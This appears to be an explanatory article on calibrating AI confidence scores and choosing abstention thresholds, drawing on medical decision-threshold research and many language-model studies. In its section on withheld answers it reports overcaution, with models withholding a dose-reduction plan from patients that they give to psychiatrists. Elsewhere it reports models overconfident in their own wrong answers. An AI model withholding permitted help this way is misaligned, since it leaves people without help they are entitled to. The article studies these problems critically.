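Gupta also tried four language models, each with and without examples in the prompt, on 1,000 of the tickets. The best of these eight set-ups, Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples, was right 47.7% of the time. After Gupta rescaled the scores to match observed accuracy, the other seven set-ups had no ticket above 0.80 and left everything to people, at a cost of 1 per ticket. The best set-up assigned 19 tickets, all correctly. Assigning all 1,000 would have cost about 2.6 per ticket, so the threshold prevented a large loss but automated almost nothing. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because the four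 models were small and their prompts named the eight queues without defining them, while the classifier had learned from 33,486 labelled tickets.

Because the costs were assumptions, Gupta repeated the analysis of the classifier with 16 combinations of costs. Only the ratio between the costs affects the threshold, so costs of 0.5 and 5, 1 and 10, and 2 and 20 all led to a threshold of 0.71 on the raw score. In 14 of the 16 combinations, using the chosen threshold cost less than either assigning every ticket or leaving every ticket to people. In the other two, a wrong assignment cost little or no more than human sorting.

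### Why a withheld answer has a cost

How much abstaining harms users is a factual question, and medical research suggests that the harm can be large. One objection to these formulas is that they set the threshold too low, because a wrong answer does harm while silence leaves users no worse off. If that were true in the airline example, the cost of abstaining would be zero and the threshold would be 1 − 0/20 = 1, so the assistant would send only answers that were certain to be right. The objection has some force when users have a good alternative, such as a phone line that answers at once.

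*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from 100 real cases in which doctors wrote to a specialist at Stanford for advice. It lists 4,249 possible actions for these cases, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9 according to whether its benefits outweighed its harms. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counts as a harm of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counts as a harm of commission. A harm counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. The benchmark also includes 1,000 versions of the cases with changes to details that should not affect the advice.

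The 2026 version of the study covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Depending on the system, the advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical adviser that recommends nothing. It could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any of the language models.

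The 37% is probably close to an upper limit on the harm that abstaining would cause in these cases, since a doctor whose assistant abstains can still ask a specialist. Most of the omissions were gaps in answers the systems gave, and an answer threshold would not have filled them. The grading program also often counted an action as omitted if the answer only implied it. The percentages describe scores on a rubric, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as rates of actual injury. An operator also should not use the study's weights of 1, 8 and 24 for mild, moderate and severe harm as measures of how bad each harm is, because the researchers chose them to keep the ranking of systems stable.

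The harm from withholding an answer also depends on who is asking. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) describes a patient with ten days' supply left of alprazolam, a sedative that can cause seizures if stopped suddenly. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, the next appointment is six weeks away, and the family doctor won't prescribe the drug. Claude Opus gave a schedule for reducing the dose in all five replies when a psychiatrist asked for one, but in none of its five replies to the patient. The replies to the patient did warn against stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a short-term prescription, and the benchmark's reference answer calls ten days too short for a safe full reduction.

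All five models that Gringras could compare withheld more from patients than from doctors. The average gap was 0.22 on a harm scale from 0 to 4, according to the study's main automated grader. Gringras wrote the scenarios to set caution against helpfulness, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The models were also probably withholding for reasons of policy, which an answer threshold doesn't govern. But the case shows why an operator can't assign one small cost to every "please see your doctor": the advice does little harm to someone with an appointment tomorrow and a great deal to someone who can't get one.

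### Costs are judgments

Doctors who face the same probabilities set different thresholds. In *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015) gave 200 clinicians descriptions of patients, varied the chance of disease at random, and asked whether they would rule the disease out, order tests or rule it in. For acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, US physicians began testing at a 3.8% chance and Swiss physicians at 0.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. US physicians stopped testing and began treating at 76% and Swiss physicians at 58%, a statistically significant difference. A patient with a 65% chance of the condition would typically get treatment in Switzerland and more tests in the United States. For influenza, Swiss physicians began testing at 32% and US physicians at 4.5%. The researchers suggest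 differences between the health systems may explain the results.

People may also state a threshold that conflicts with their own estimates of harm. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five studies of when clinicians start tuberculosis treatment without a confirmed diagnosis. Thresholds calculated from the harms of the disease and the treatment were about 2% to 3%, but most physicians said they would not treat below a 20% to 50% probability of tuberculosis. Under the treatment formula, a 2.5% threshold means the benefit of treatment is 39 times the harm, while a 25% threshold means it is only three times the harm. The calculated thresholds stayed low even when researchers used the clinicians' own estimates of the risks.

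One explanation is that clinicians feel worse about harm they cause than about harm they allow. In *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015) include this in the formula by adjusting the threshold for regret over giving a harmful treatment and regret over withholding a beneficial one. An airline's staff may have a similar bias, because they receive complaints about wrong answers but rarely hear from passengers who gave up after getting no answer. They will probably ask for a threshold that is too high.

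An operator can test for this by asking for the costs and the threshold separately. If a manager wants the assistant to be 95% sure before answering and escalation costs 4, an error must cost 4/0.05 = 80. If the same manager puts the cost of an error at 20, one of the figures needs to change. A rough estimate of the error cost is enough, since any value from 16 to about 27 gives a threshold between 0.75 and 0.85. In the ticket study, moving the threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 raised the average cost by only 5%.

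### When the provider does not know the stakes

The company that trains a model rarely knows how people will use the model's answers. The airline knows more and can look up what refunds and complaints have cost, so it can better set the default threshold. The model company would supply scores that track correctness and let each customer choose a threshold. Medical laboratories similarly report a value and leave the treatment decision to the doctor and patient.

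The airline has an incentive to leave out costs that fall on other people. Suppose an error costs 20, of which passengers bear 12. An airline that counts only its own 8 would set the threshold at 1 − 4/8 = 0.50 and send many drafts that are not worth the risk to passengers. A company can also set the threshold too high if it bears the blame for errors but not the cost of withholding answers. Gringras compares this to defensive medicine, in which doctors order unnecessary tests to protect themselves from lawsuits.

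Stakes also vary between users. De Rooij and colleagues report a treatment threshold of 3.4% for unstable hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis, and 79.6% for stable ones. The threshold also depends on the patient's values. In a formula from *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), it doubles for a patient who gives twice as much weight to the harms of treatment.

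One way to allow for this is to estimate the stakes from the question itself. For their benchmark of 15,000 questions, Lei and colleagues had language models read four questions at a time and pick those where a failure would matter most and least, then converted the choices into a weight for failure on each question. With failures weighted this way, a more accurate model is not always more useful. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for GPT-5, but its utility score was slightly lower because it also answered more of the questions that it should have refused. The method can separate a question about a drug dose from an algebra exercise, but it can't tell whether the person asking about a refund is curious or about to cancel.

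If the assistant can't tell either, it should use the average cost of an error, which may be far from the typical cost. Suppose nine in ten passengers are only curious, and a wrong answer costs each of them 5. The tenth is about to cancel an expensive ticket, and a wrong answer costs 155. The average is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 155 = 20, which gives the same threshold as before, 0.80. A threshold based on the typical passenger would be 1 − 4/5 = 0.20, so the assistant would answer the tenth passenger even when it had only a 20% chance of being right.

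Asking passengers about their stakes can be better than averaging the stakes across them. Suppose a draft has a 0.70 chance of being correct for either kind of passenger. Escalating it costs 4, and checking it costs 2.8. The assistant could instead ask, "Are you about to cancel?", which tries the passenger's patience at a cost of 0.5. It would then send the draft to the 90% who are only curious, at an average cost of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, and escalate for the other 10% at a cost of 4. The average total is 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.25, which is less than the 2.8 for checking every draft.

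## Test whether the confidence score tracks correctness

The calculations so far treated the chance that a draft is correct as known. In practice, an operator has only a raw score, which may be lower than that chance, as in Gupta's ticket study, or higher. To learn what a score means, the operator needs a few hundred drafts that someone has marked right or wrong. The operator can then check whether correct drafts tend to score higher than wrong ones, and whether the scores match how often drafts are correct.

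### Ranking and calibration

The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and an uninformative score gives 0.5. For calibration, researchers often use the expected calibration error. They group answers with similar scores, measure the gap between each group's average score and its share of correct answers, and average the gaps.

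A confidence score can be well calibrated without ranking right answers above wrong ones, and vice versa. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) describes a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence in every answer. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5, so no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

In an opposite case from mathematics, the scores were badly wrong as probabilities but still helped distinguish the problems the model could settle from those it couldn't. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and state a probability for each. On the 87 conjectures that were clearly stated and still open, the average stated probability was 62%, but the model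 settled only nine (10%). The AUROC was still 0.71. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures with a stated probability of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. The AUROC estimate is rough because it rests on only nine successes, but a mathematician could reasonably use these scores to decide which conjecture to try first.

### What recalibration repairs

Suppose the airline has checked 400 of its assistant's drafts, 100 at each of four scores. As before, a wrong answer costs 20 and escalating costs 4, so the answer threshold is 0.80.

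| Raw score | Correct drafts out of 100 | Recalibrated score | Average cost of sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 92 | 0.92 | 1.6 |
| 0.90 | 78 | 0.78 | 4.4 |
| 0.70 | 60 | 0.60 | 8.0 |
| 0.50 | 45 | 0.45 | 11.0 |

If the airline applies the threshold to the raw scores, the assistant sends the drafts scored 0.90. Of these drafts, 22 in 100 are wrong, so sending them incurs an average loss of 4.4 per draft, more than escalating them would. Recalibration replaces each raw score with the observed share of correct drafts with that score. The 0.90 becomes 0.78, so the assistant escalates those drafts.

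Recalibration doesn't change the ranking of the drafts, so the AUROC is 0.73 both before and after. The expected calibration error falls from 0.085 to zero on these 400 drafts, though it would be somewhat higher on new ones. The airline could get the same decisions by keeping the raw scores and moving the threshold to 0.95. Neither method can pick out the 22 wrong drafts among the 100 that scored 0.90, which would require a score that better separates right drafts from wrong ones.

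One hundred drafts per score is also a small sample. With 78 correct out of 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 85%. That range is enough to reject a true share of 90%, but not to be sure that it is below 80%.

When scores take many values, researchers usually fit a smooth rising curve instead of a table. Grimbly used Platt scaling to do this for seven open models on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages, and the calibration error fell from 0.43 to about 0.05. Grimbly also measured the share of these questions a model could answer without exceeding its own error rate in English, which was 7.6% before recalibration and 7.5% after. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have raised the share to 51%.

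### Token probability and stated confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. A token-probability score combines the probabilities of the tokens in the draft, often as a geometric mean, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 score 0.76. The score measures how predictable the wording is given the prompt. A correct answer can score low because the model could have phrased it in many ways, and a popular misconception can score high.

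The confidence score depends heavily on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text that preceded them. The average token score was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76, so the prompt changed how the scores ranked the answers as well as how high the scores were. An operator should therefore measure the score and set the threshold with the prompt that the assistant uses in practice.

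A high confidence score can even predict a wrong answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a model that can answer with or without writing out its reasoning first. A high token probability predicted a correct answer with reasoning off and a wrong answer with it on. Training a model to be a chat assistant can also worsen its calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after this training. Accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points, but the calibration error rose by about 16.

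Many commercial providers don't disclose token probabilities, so operators often ask the model to state its confidence as a number. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested this on 15 models with 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and always says 25% gets 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while five models did worse than the guesser, the worst being Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. (The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it isn't a pure measure of calibration.)

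Newer models still differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, but slightly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

Recalibration could correct an average confidence of 98%, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones if nearly every answer gets the same score. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Larger models can have the same problem on an unfamiliar task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study in guessing an author's age, found that stated confidence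 carried no usable information about correctness in five of six frontier models.

### Agreement and internal activity

Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, is a score based on agreement among repeated replies to the same question. It groups the replies by meaning, so that "refundable" and "you can get your money back" count as the same answer. The score is the sum of −*q* ln *q* over all groups, where *q* is the share of replies in a group. Ten replies that split seven to three between two meanings give 0.61. Ten replies with the same meaning give 0, the most confident value, even if all ten are wrong.

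A probe is a small classifier that works on the model's hidden states instead of its wording. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. The simplest version of a probe, which *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) uses as its baseline, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The weights come from training on answers already marked right or wrong.

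Hidden states can contain information that the other scores miss. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models*, had two models estimate the chance of sepsis and two heart conditions in 660 hospital patients. Token probabilities and stated percentages did no better than chance, while a classifier trained on the models' hidden states did better. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on hidden states taken after the model had read a question but before it began to answer. These probes predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. Since no answer existed yet, they were probably measuring how hard the question was for the model, which would not reveal an error in a particular answer.

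The main weakness of probes is that they may work only on data like their training data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports near-random performance on other datasets. More recent probes transfer better. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), small non-linear probes trained only on trivia beat conventional ones in five of six tests on other datasets. Operators also need access to the model's hidden states, which commercial providers rarely give. *Grounding Probes* (2026) avoids this by passing the finished answer through a separate open model and probing that model. The AUROC for detecting answers with unsupported claims was 0.88 to 0.89, although calibration worsened where errors were more or less common than in the data as a whole.

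All of these scores are worse at detecting errors that a model repeats every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sampled 15 extra replies to each question and separated the wrong answers that never changed in meaning from those that did. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

| Score | Errors that vary between replies | Errors that repeat every time |
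|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe combined with one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Larger models made fewer errors that vary, but about as many errors that repeat, or slightly more. In all ten of Althoubi's comparisons, turning reasoning on made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. But reasoning also made wrong answers much rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the replies were correct fell from 37% to 14%.

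### Random variation and bias

Laboratories distinguish between random variation and bias as causes of measurement error. Random variation differs from one measurement to the next, so averaging several measurements reduces it. Averaging doesn't reduce bias, because bias shifts every measurement of the same patient in the same direction.

Yun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Plasma Phosphorylated Tau 217 Cutoffs for Amyloid Pathology and Kidney Function*, measured both random variation and bias in blood tests for p-tau217, one of the two proteins in the Lumipulse ratio. They compared blood levels with amyloid brain scans in 2,571 people in South Korea. Repeated measurements with the main assay varied randomly by about 8%. The bias came from patients' other conditions. People with kidney disease, anaemia or low body weight had higher levels of the protein than others with the same amount of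 amyloid. The next table shows how this affected the standard cut-off of 0.44 picograms per millilitre.

| Group | People | Accuracy at 0.44 | Specificity at 0.44 | Best cut-off for the group | Accuracy at that cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,571 | 91% | 87% | 0.44 | 91% |
| Kidney disease | 126 | 65% | 49% | 0.68 | 83% |
| Advanced kidney disease | 28 | 46% | 17% | 0.94 | 86% |
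| Anaemia | 274 | 80% | 66% | 0.60 | 86% |
| Underweight | 94 | 91% | 77% | 0.64 | 91% |
| Obesity | 242 | 88% | 87% | 0.45 | 88% |

Of the 18 people with advanced kidney disease and no amyloid, 15 tested positive. A higher cut-off corrected most of these errors, but Yun and colleagues chose each group's cut-off using the same people they tested it on, which makes the result look better than it is. Obesity made almost no difference to the best cut-off.

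An indeterminate zone only partly protected against the bias. With the study's standard zone, a quarter of the patients with advanced kidney disease had an indeterminate result, but 38% of the remaining results were wrong, because the bias had pushed many scores above the zone's upper boundary. A third assay may work better because it divides p-tau217 by the ordinary form of the same protein, which cancels out anything that raises both forms equally. None of the conditions affected this ratio, but only nine people with kidney disease had this test.

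### What biases a model's confidence

Sampling a reply is partly random, so the confidence score varies from one draft to the next. Averaging over several samples reduces this variation, but it doesn't remove errors that the model makes repeatedly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) pooled different people's tests of GPT-4.1 on a set of difficult science questions. On 28% of the questions, the model was confidently wrong in every person's runs. Some of this agreement came from the position of the answer options, since accuracy fell when the researchers shuffled them.

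The effect of language is as large as some of the effects in the blood test. In Grimbly's study, the AUROC of token probability was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Part of this gap may come from harder questions, because it almost disappeared when Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions so that accuracy was the same in both groups. When Grimbly instead compared questions that were equally difficult in English, 54% to 91% of the gap remained. The models still made more errors in the African languages, so we can't tell from the data whether their confidence tracked correctness less well or the questions were harder for them.

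The cause matters less to the operator than whether a new threshold would help. The blood test still ranked kidney patients fairly well, so a new cut-off recovered most of the lost performance. In the African languages, the confidence score ranked answers poorly, and a stricter threshold would withhold nearly every answer.

A model's stated confidence can depend on how an answer is spelled. Kim and Kang gave models answers and asked how likely each was to be correct. On trivia questions, writing a correct answer in its standard form instead of another accepted form raised stated confidence by 11 percentage points. Across all their datasets, stated confidence was only 6 points higher for correct answers than for plausible wrong ones. Rewording the request for confidence also changes the score, though *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that larger models' scores varied less.

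Answer length can make a score look better than it is. In the *Grounding Probes* data, length alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.71 on question answering, but did no better than chance on summaries. A score that partly tracks length could therefore pass a test on one task and fail on the other. Calibration can also vary by subject. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was badly overconfident on spatial puzzles and slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without having been there. Using one recalibration curve for both would lower its scores on the second kind of question, which were already too low.

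An operator can check for these effects by repeating the table of 400 drafts for each language, subject and length range. If drafts scored 0.90 are right 88% of the time in English and 60% in Swahili, each language needs its own curve. Separate curves can also improve the ranking across all traffic, because English drafts then rank above Swahili drafts with the same raw score.

### When a model judges its own answer

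Asking a model to check its own draft seems circular, because whatever produced a wrong draft, such as an outdated baggage rule in the training data, will also make the draft look right. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports strong evidence of this in six open models that answer questions about medical images. In a fresh session, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. The odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had produced the answer itself, even though the prompt did not say where the answer came from. When the models solved the problem again without seeing their first answer, they made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time.

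A check this weak is seldom worth running. The airline's earlier check passed 20% of wrong drafts and was worth running when a draft's chance of being correct was between 0.53 and 0.95. If it passed 71% of wrong drafts and nothing else changed, that range would shrink to 0.78–0.86.

Models are also more confident in answers labelled as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six models identical answers, presented either as the model's own reply or as the user's text. Confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher for the model's "own" answers, depending on how the researchers measured it. Presenting the draft as the user's text reduces this overconfidence, but it can't correct errors the model has learned. In Kim and Kang's tests, which didn't say who wrote the answers, models were about as confident in their own wrong answers as in the correct ones.

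Self-assessment before answering has similar limits. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide whether to solve a problem or hand it to a stronger system. On mathematics problems, a small Qwen model's decisions scored 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Measuring agreement among five sampled answers scored 0.78, and special training raised the score for the model's own decisions to 0.80.

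Self-checks catch some errors. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that a model readily rejected clearly wrong answers, and that detection depended on how plausible an answer was and who had produced it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten AI agents on command-line tasks and found that 93% of the errors they flagged in their own work were real, but that they missed many others. It therefore makes sense to withhold a draft that fails a self-check, but passing is only a weak reason to send it.

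Adding different evidence helps more than asking again. In Tan and colleagues' study, one model repeated the same error every time on some questions. A second model did so on only 9.6% of those questions, which is why adding its probe improved detection. Jin and colleagues had the model name one visible detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but it also rejected 12% of the correct ones. The airline could similarly ask how many hours after booking the fare rules allow a refund, then compare that number with the draft.

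## Place the boundaries on data

A doctor or operator who knows how certain a decision must be still needs a set of cases with known outcomes to find the scores that provide that certainty. Medical researchers have three main methods for setting an indeterminate zone from these cases. On the same data, one method can leave more than twice as many patients undecided as another.

### Three medical methods

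The two-graph ROC method starts from a required sensitivity and specificity, usually both 90% or both 95%. If sick people tend to score higher and both requirements are 95%, the rule-out boundary is the score that 5% of sick people fall below, and the rule-in boundary is the score that 5% of healthy people exceed. Prevalence doesn't affect either boundary, because each depends on only one group.

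Coste and Pouchot's method, from *A grey zone for quantitative diagnostic and screening tests*, starts with how likely disease should be after a positive result and how unlikely it should be after a negative one. Landsheer works through their example of a blood test for iron deficiency in children, where the prevalence is 10%. Missing a deficiency can do serious harm, so the probability of deficiency after a negative result should be at most 0.001. Treating a healthy child has few side effects, so a probability of 0.7 is enough for a positive result.

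The odds of deficiency are 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 before the test and must be at least 0.7/0.3 = 7/3 after a positive result. A positive result therefore needs a likelihood ratio of at least 21. After a negative result the odds must be at most 0.001/0.999 = 1/999, so the likelihood ratio must be at most 9/999, or about 0.009. A single cut-off would need about 99% sensitivity and 95% specificity to meet both limits. The iron test is much weaker than that. In data on 210 children, 43 of them deficient, the grey zone covered 88% of the children. Two-graph ROC with a 95% requirement left 72% undecided.

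Landsheer's own method, the uncertain interval, starts at the score where the two groups' curves cross. It marks off a range around that score in which the test performs little better than chance, for example with a sensitivity and specificity of 55% or 60%. On the iron test, this interval contained 39% of the children.

Landsheer also applied all three methods to the muscular dystrophy data, where the best single cut-off classified 83% of the women correctly.

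| Method | Requirement | Undecided | Accuracy among the rest | Correct results per 100 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-graph ROC | 95% sensitivity and specificity | 53% | 89% | 42 |
| Grey zone | 95% chance of being a carrier after a positive result, 5% after a negative one | 42% | 89% | 51 |
| Uncertain interval | 60% sensitivity and specificity inside the zone | 20% | 85% | 68 |

*Interval of Uncertainty*, Landsheer's 2016 paper, reports that two-graph ROC's developers claimed sensitivity and specificity would both be at least 95% among people with a definite result. In the muscular dystrophy data, sensitivity was 93% and specificity was 86%. The method limits false positives to 5 in every 100 non-carriers, but 65 of those 100 have no definite result, so the five errors fall among the other 35, an error rate of 14%. Among carriers, 31 in 100 have no definite result, and five errors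 among the other 69 give an error rate of 7%.

The grey zone missed its targets too. Landsheer recalculated that a positive result meant a 90% chance of being a carrier, not the target of 95%, and a negative result meant a 7% chance, not the target of 5%. The uncertain interval does meet its requirement, but only because the requirement concerns the people inside the interval. A doctor can't use it to control the error rate among everyone else.

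### The price of a stricter requirement

The Lumipulse test for Alzheimer's disease shows how quickly the indeterminate range can grow. *Clinical performance of the fully automated Lumipulse plasma p‐tau217 assay* (Dyer, Dunne and colleagues, 2025) applied two-graph boundaries to results from 148 patients at a Dublin memory clinic. The study used the p-tau217 level alone, rather than the ratio the FDA cleared, and compared it with spinal fluid tests.

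| Required sensitivity and specificity | Indeterminate results | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16.9% | 91.3% | 83.3% |
| 95% | 30.4% | 94.5% | 87.5% |
| 97.5% | 42.6% | 94.3% | 93.8% |

Tightening the requirement from 90% to 97.5% moved 38 more patients into the indeterminate zone. This cut the number of wrong results from 15 to 5, but 28 patients lost a correct result. If every patient in the zone then had a lumbar puncture to collect spinal fluid, preventing one error would take about four extra punctures. The last step, from 95% to 97.5%, did not improve positive results. The test met an expert group's guideline for these blood tests, which accepts at most 20% indeterminate results at the 90% level.

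Sometimes no boundary on a test's results can meet the requirement set for it. In *Comparing Methods for Identifying an Intermediate Range of Test Result*, Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues examined three blood tests in 701 children with suspected serious bacterial infection. Two-graph ROC at 90% left 55% to 64% of the children undecided. The grey zone method, with target predictive values of 0.9 for a positive result and 0.1 for a negative one, gave no rule-out boundary for any of the tests, so no child could have a negative result. The researchers' own method leaves a result undecided only if its likelihood ratio is between 0.5 and 2. It left only 11% of the children undecided for white blood cell count and 27% for procalcitonin, a protein that rises in bacterial infections, but it also gave no rule-out boundary for the third test.

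### The risk-coverage curve

For a language model, the closest counterpart to Coste and Pouchot's targets is a limit on selective risk. Selective risk counts errors only among sent answers, so it avoids the mistake that made the medical methods miss their targets. The operator sorts a set of marked drafts by confidence score, calculates coverage and selective risk at every possible threshold, and plots one against the other to get the risk-coverage curve.

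The airline's 400 checked drafts give this curve:

| Lowest raw score sent | Coverage | Selective risk | Error rate at that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 25% | 8% | 8% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 15% | 22% |
| 0.70 | 75% | 23% | 40% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 31% | 55% |

An airline that accepts a selective risk of 15% would send the drafts scored 0.90, even though 22% of them are wrong and the airline's break-even point is 20%. The accurate drafts scored 0.99 lower the average error rate, which hides the loss. An operator who knows the costs should therefore use the last column. A limit on selective risk is better when a contract or regulator sets a maximum error rate.

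After choosing the threshold, the operator freezes it, along with the model, the prompt and the scoring method. Finally, the operator measures coverage and selective risk on a test set that was not used to choose the threshold.

### Correct answers lost to abstention

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) gives a full set of thresholds for a prompt-only method. The model lists the information it needs to answer a question, rates its confidence in each piece from 0 to 1, and answers only if the average reaches the threshold. Şenol tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. In the baseline, the same models reasoned step by step and always answered.

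| Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy among answers | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 100% | 86.9% | 13.1% |
| 0.50 | 94.5% | 88.5% | 10.9% |
| 0.70 | 94.3% | 88.6% | 10.8% |
| 0.80 | 93.7% | 88.8% | 10.5% |
| 0.90 | 87.6% | 89.7% | 8.9% |

The drop from 13.1% to 8.9% is about a third, but part of it comes from answering fewer questions. Withholding 12.4% of answers at random would have reduced wrong answers to 11.5%. Selective risk, which doesn't fall when a system abstains at random, went from 13.1% to 10.3%. Thresholds from 0.50 to 0.80 gave almost the same results because the models' confidence ratings clustered at a few high values.

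Şenol checked what the baseline had answered on the questions where the method abstained. At a threshold of 0.90, the models abstained on about 100 questions each, and on average the baseline had been right on 68.7% of them. Abstaining therefore withheld about two correct answers for every wrong one. That is still much better than withholding answers at random, because only 13.1% of those would have been wrong, compared with 31.3% here. Abstaining is worthwhile if an error is more than about 3.2 times as bad as an abstention (1/0.313 = 3.2), and in the airline example the ratio is five.

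The results were better on 300 questions that people had typed into a search engine. Wrong answers fell from 41.2% to 27.4% of all questions, with 83% coverage. The same threshold of 0.90 gave a selective risk of 33% on these questions and 10% on the other set, so an operator can't copy a threshold from a published study and expect the same error rate. The method also needs three model calls per question instead of one.

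### Why the test set must be separate

When a threshold is chosen because it performs best on a set of cases, part of that performance is luck. To measure this effect, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, treated 44,503 people from 100 studies as a complete population and drew 1,000 random samples of each of four sizes. In each sample they picked the cut-off with the highest combined sensitivity and specificity, then measured its accuracy on the same people. Sensitivity was 6.4 percentage points too high on average with 100 people per sample, and 1.8 points too high with 1,000. Real studies of depression questionnaires are usually closer to the smaller size. A review of 172 of them found a median of 194 participants, about 20 of whom had depression.

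An operator can allow for sampling error when choosing the threshold. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, calculate an upper confidence bound on selective risk at each candidate threshold. Among the thresholds whose bound is within the target, they choose the one with the highest coverage. *COIN* (2025) uses the same approach. Dong and Shinnou prefer the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is the highest true error rate consistent with the data at the chosen confidence level. Of the airline's 100 drafts scored 0.99, eight were wrong, and the 95% bound is about 14%. If the airline's target were 10%, a measured error rate of 8% would not be low enough to certify that the target was met.

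The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, with semantic entropy as the score. Dong and Shinnou randomly split the questions into a calibration half and a test half 100 times and averaged the results.

| Target for selective risk | Coverage on the test half | Selective risk on the test half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 77% | 9.2% |
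| 15% | 88% | 14.2% |
| 20% | 97% | 19.2% |
| 25% | 100% | 21.1% |

A weaker model, Vicuna-13B, could rarely meet the 5% target. In 86 of the 100 splits, no threshold passed and the method returned "unattainable". In the other 14, the chosen threshold let through only 4% of the answers, and the average selective risk of those answers on the test half was 5.5%, above the target. This is consistent with the guarantee, under which finding no threshold counts as a success. But it shows the danger of drawing new calibration sets until one passes, because the sets that pass are likely to understate the risk by chance.

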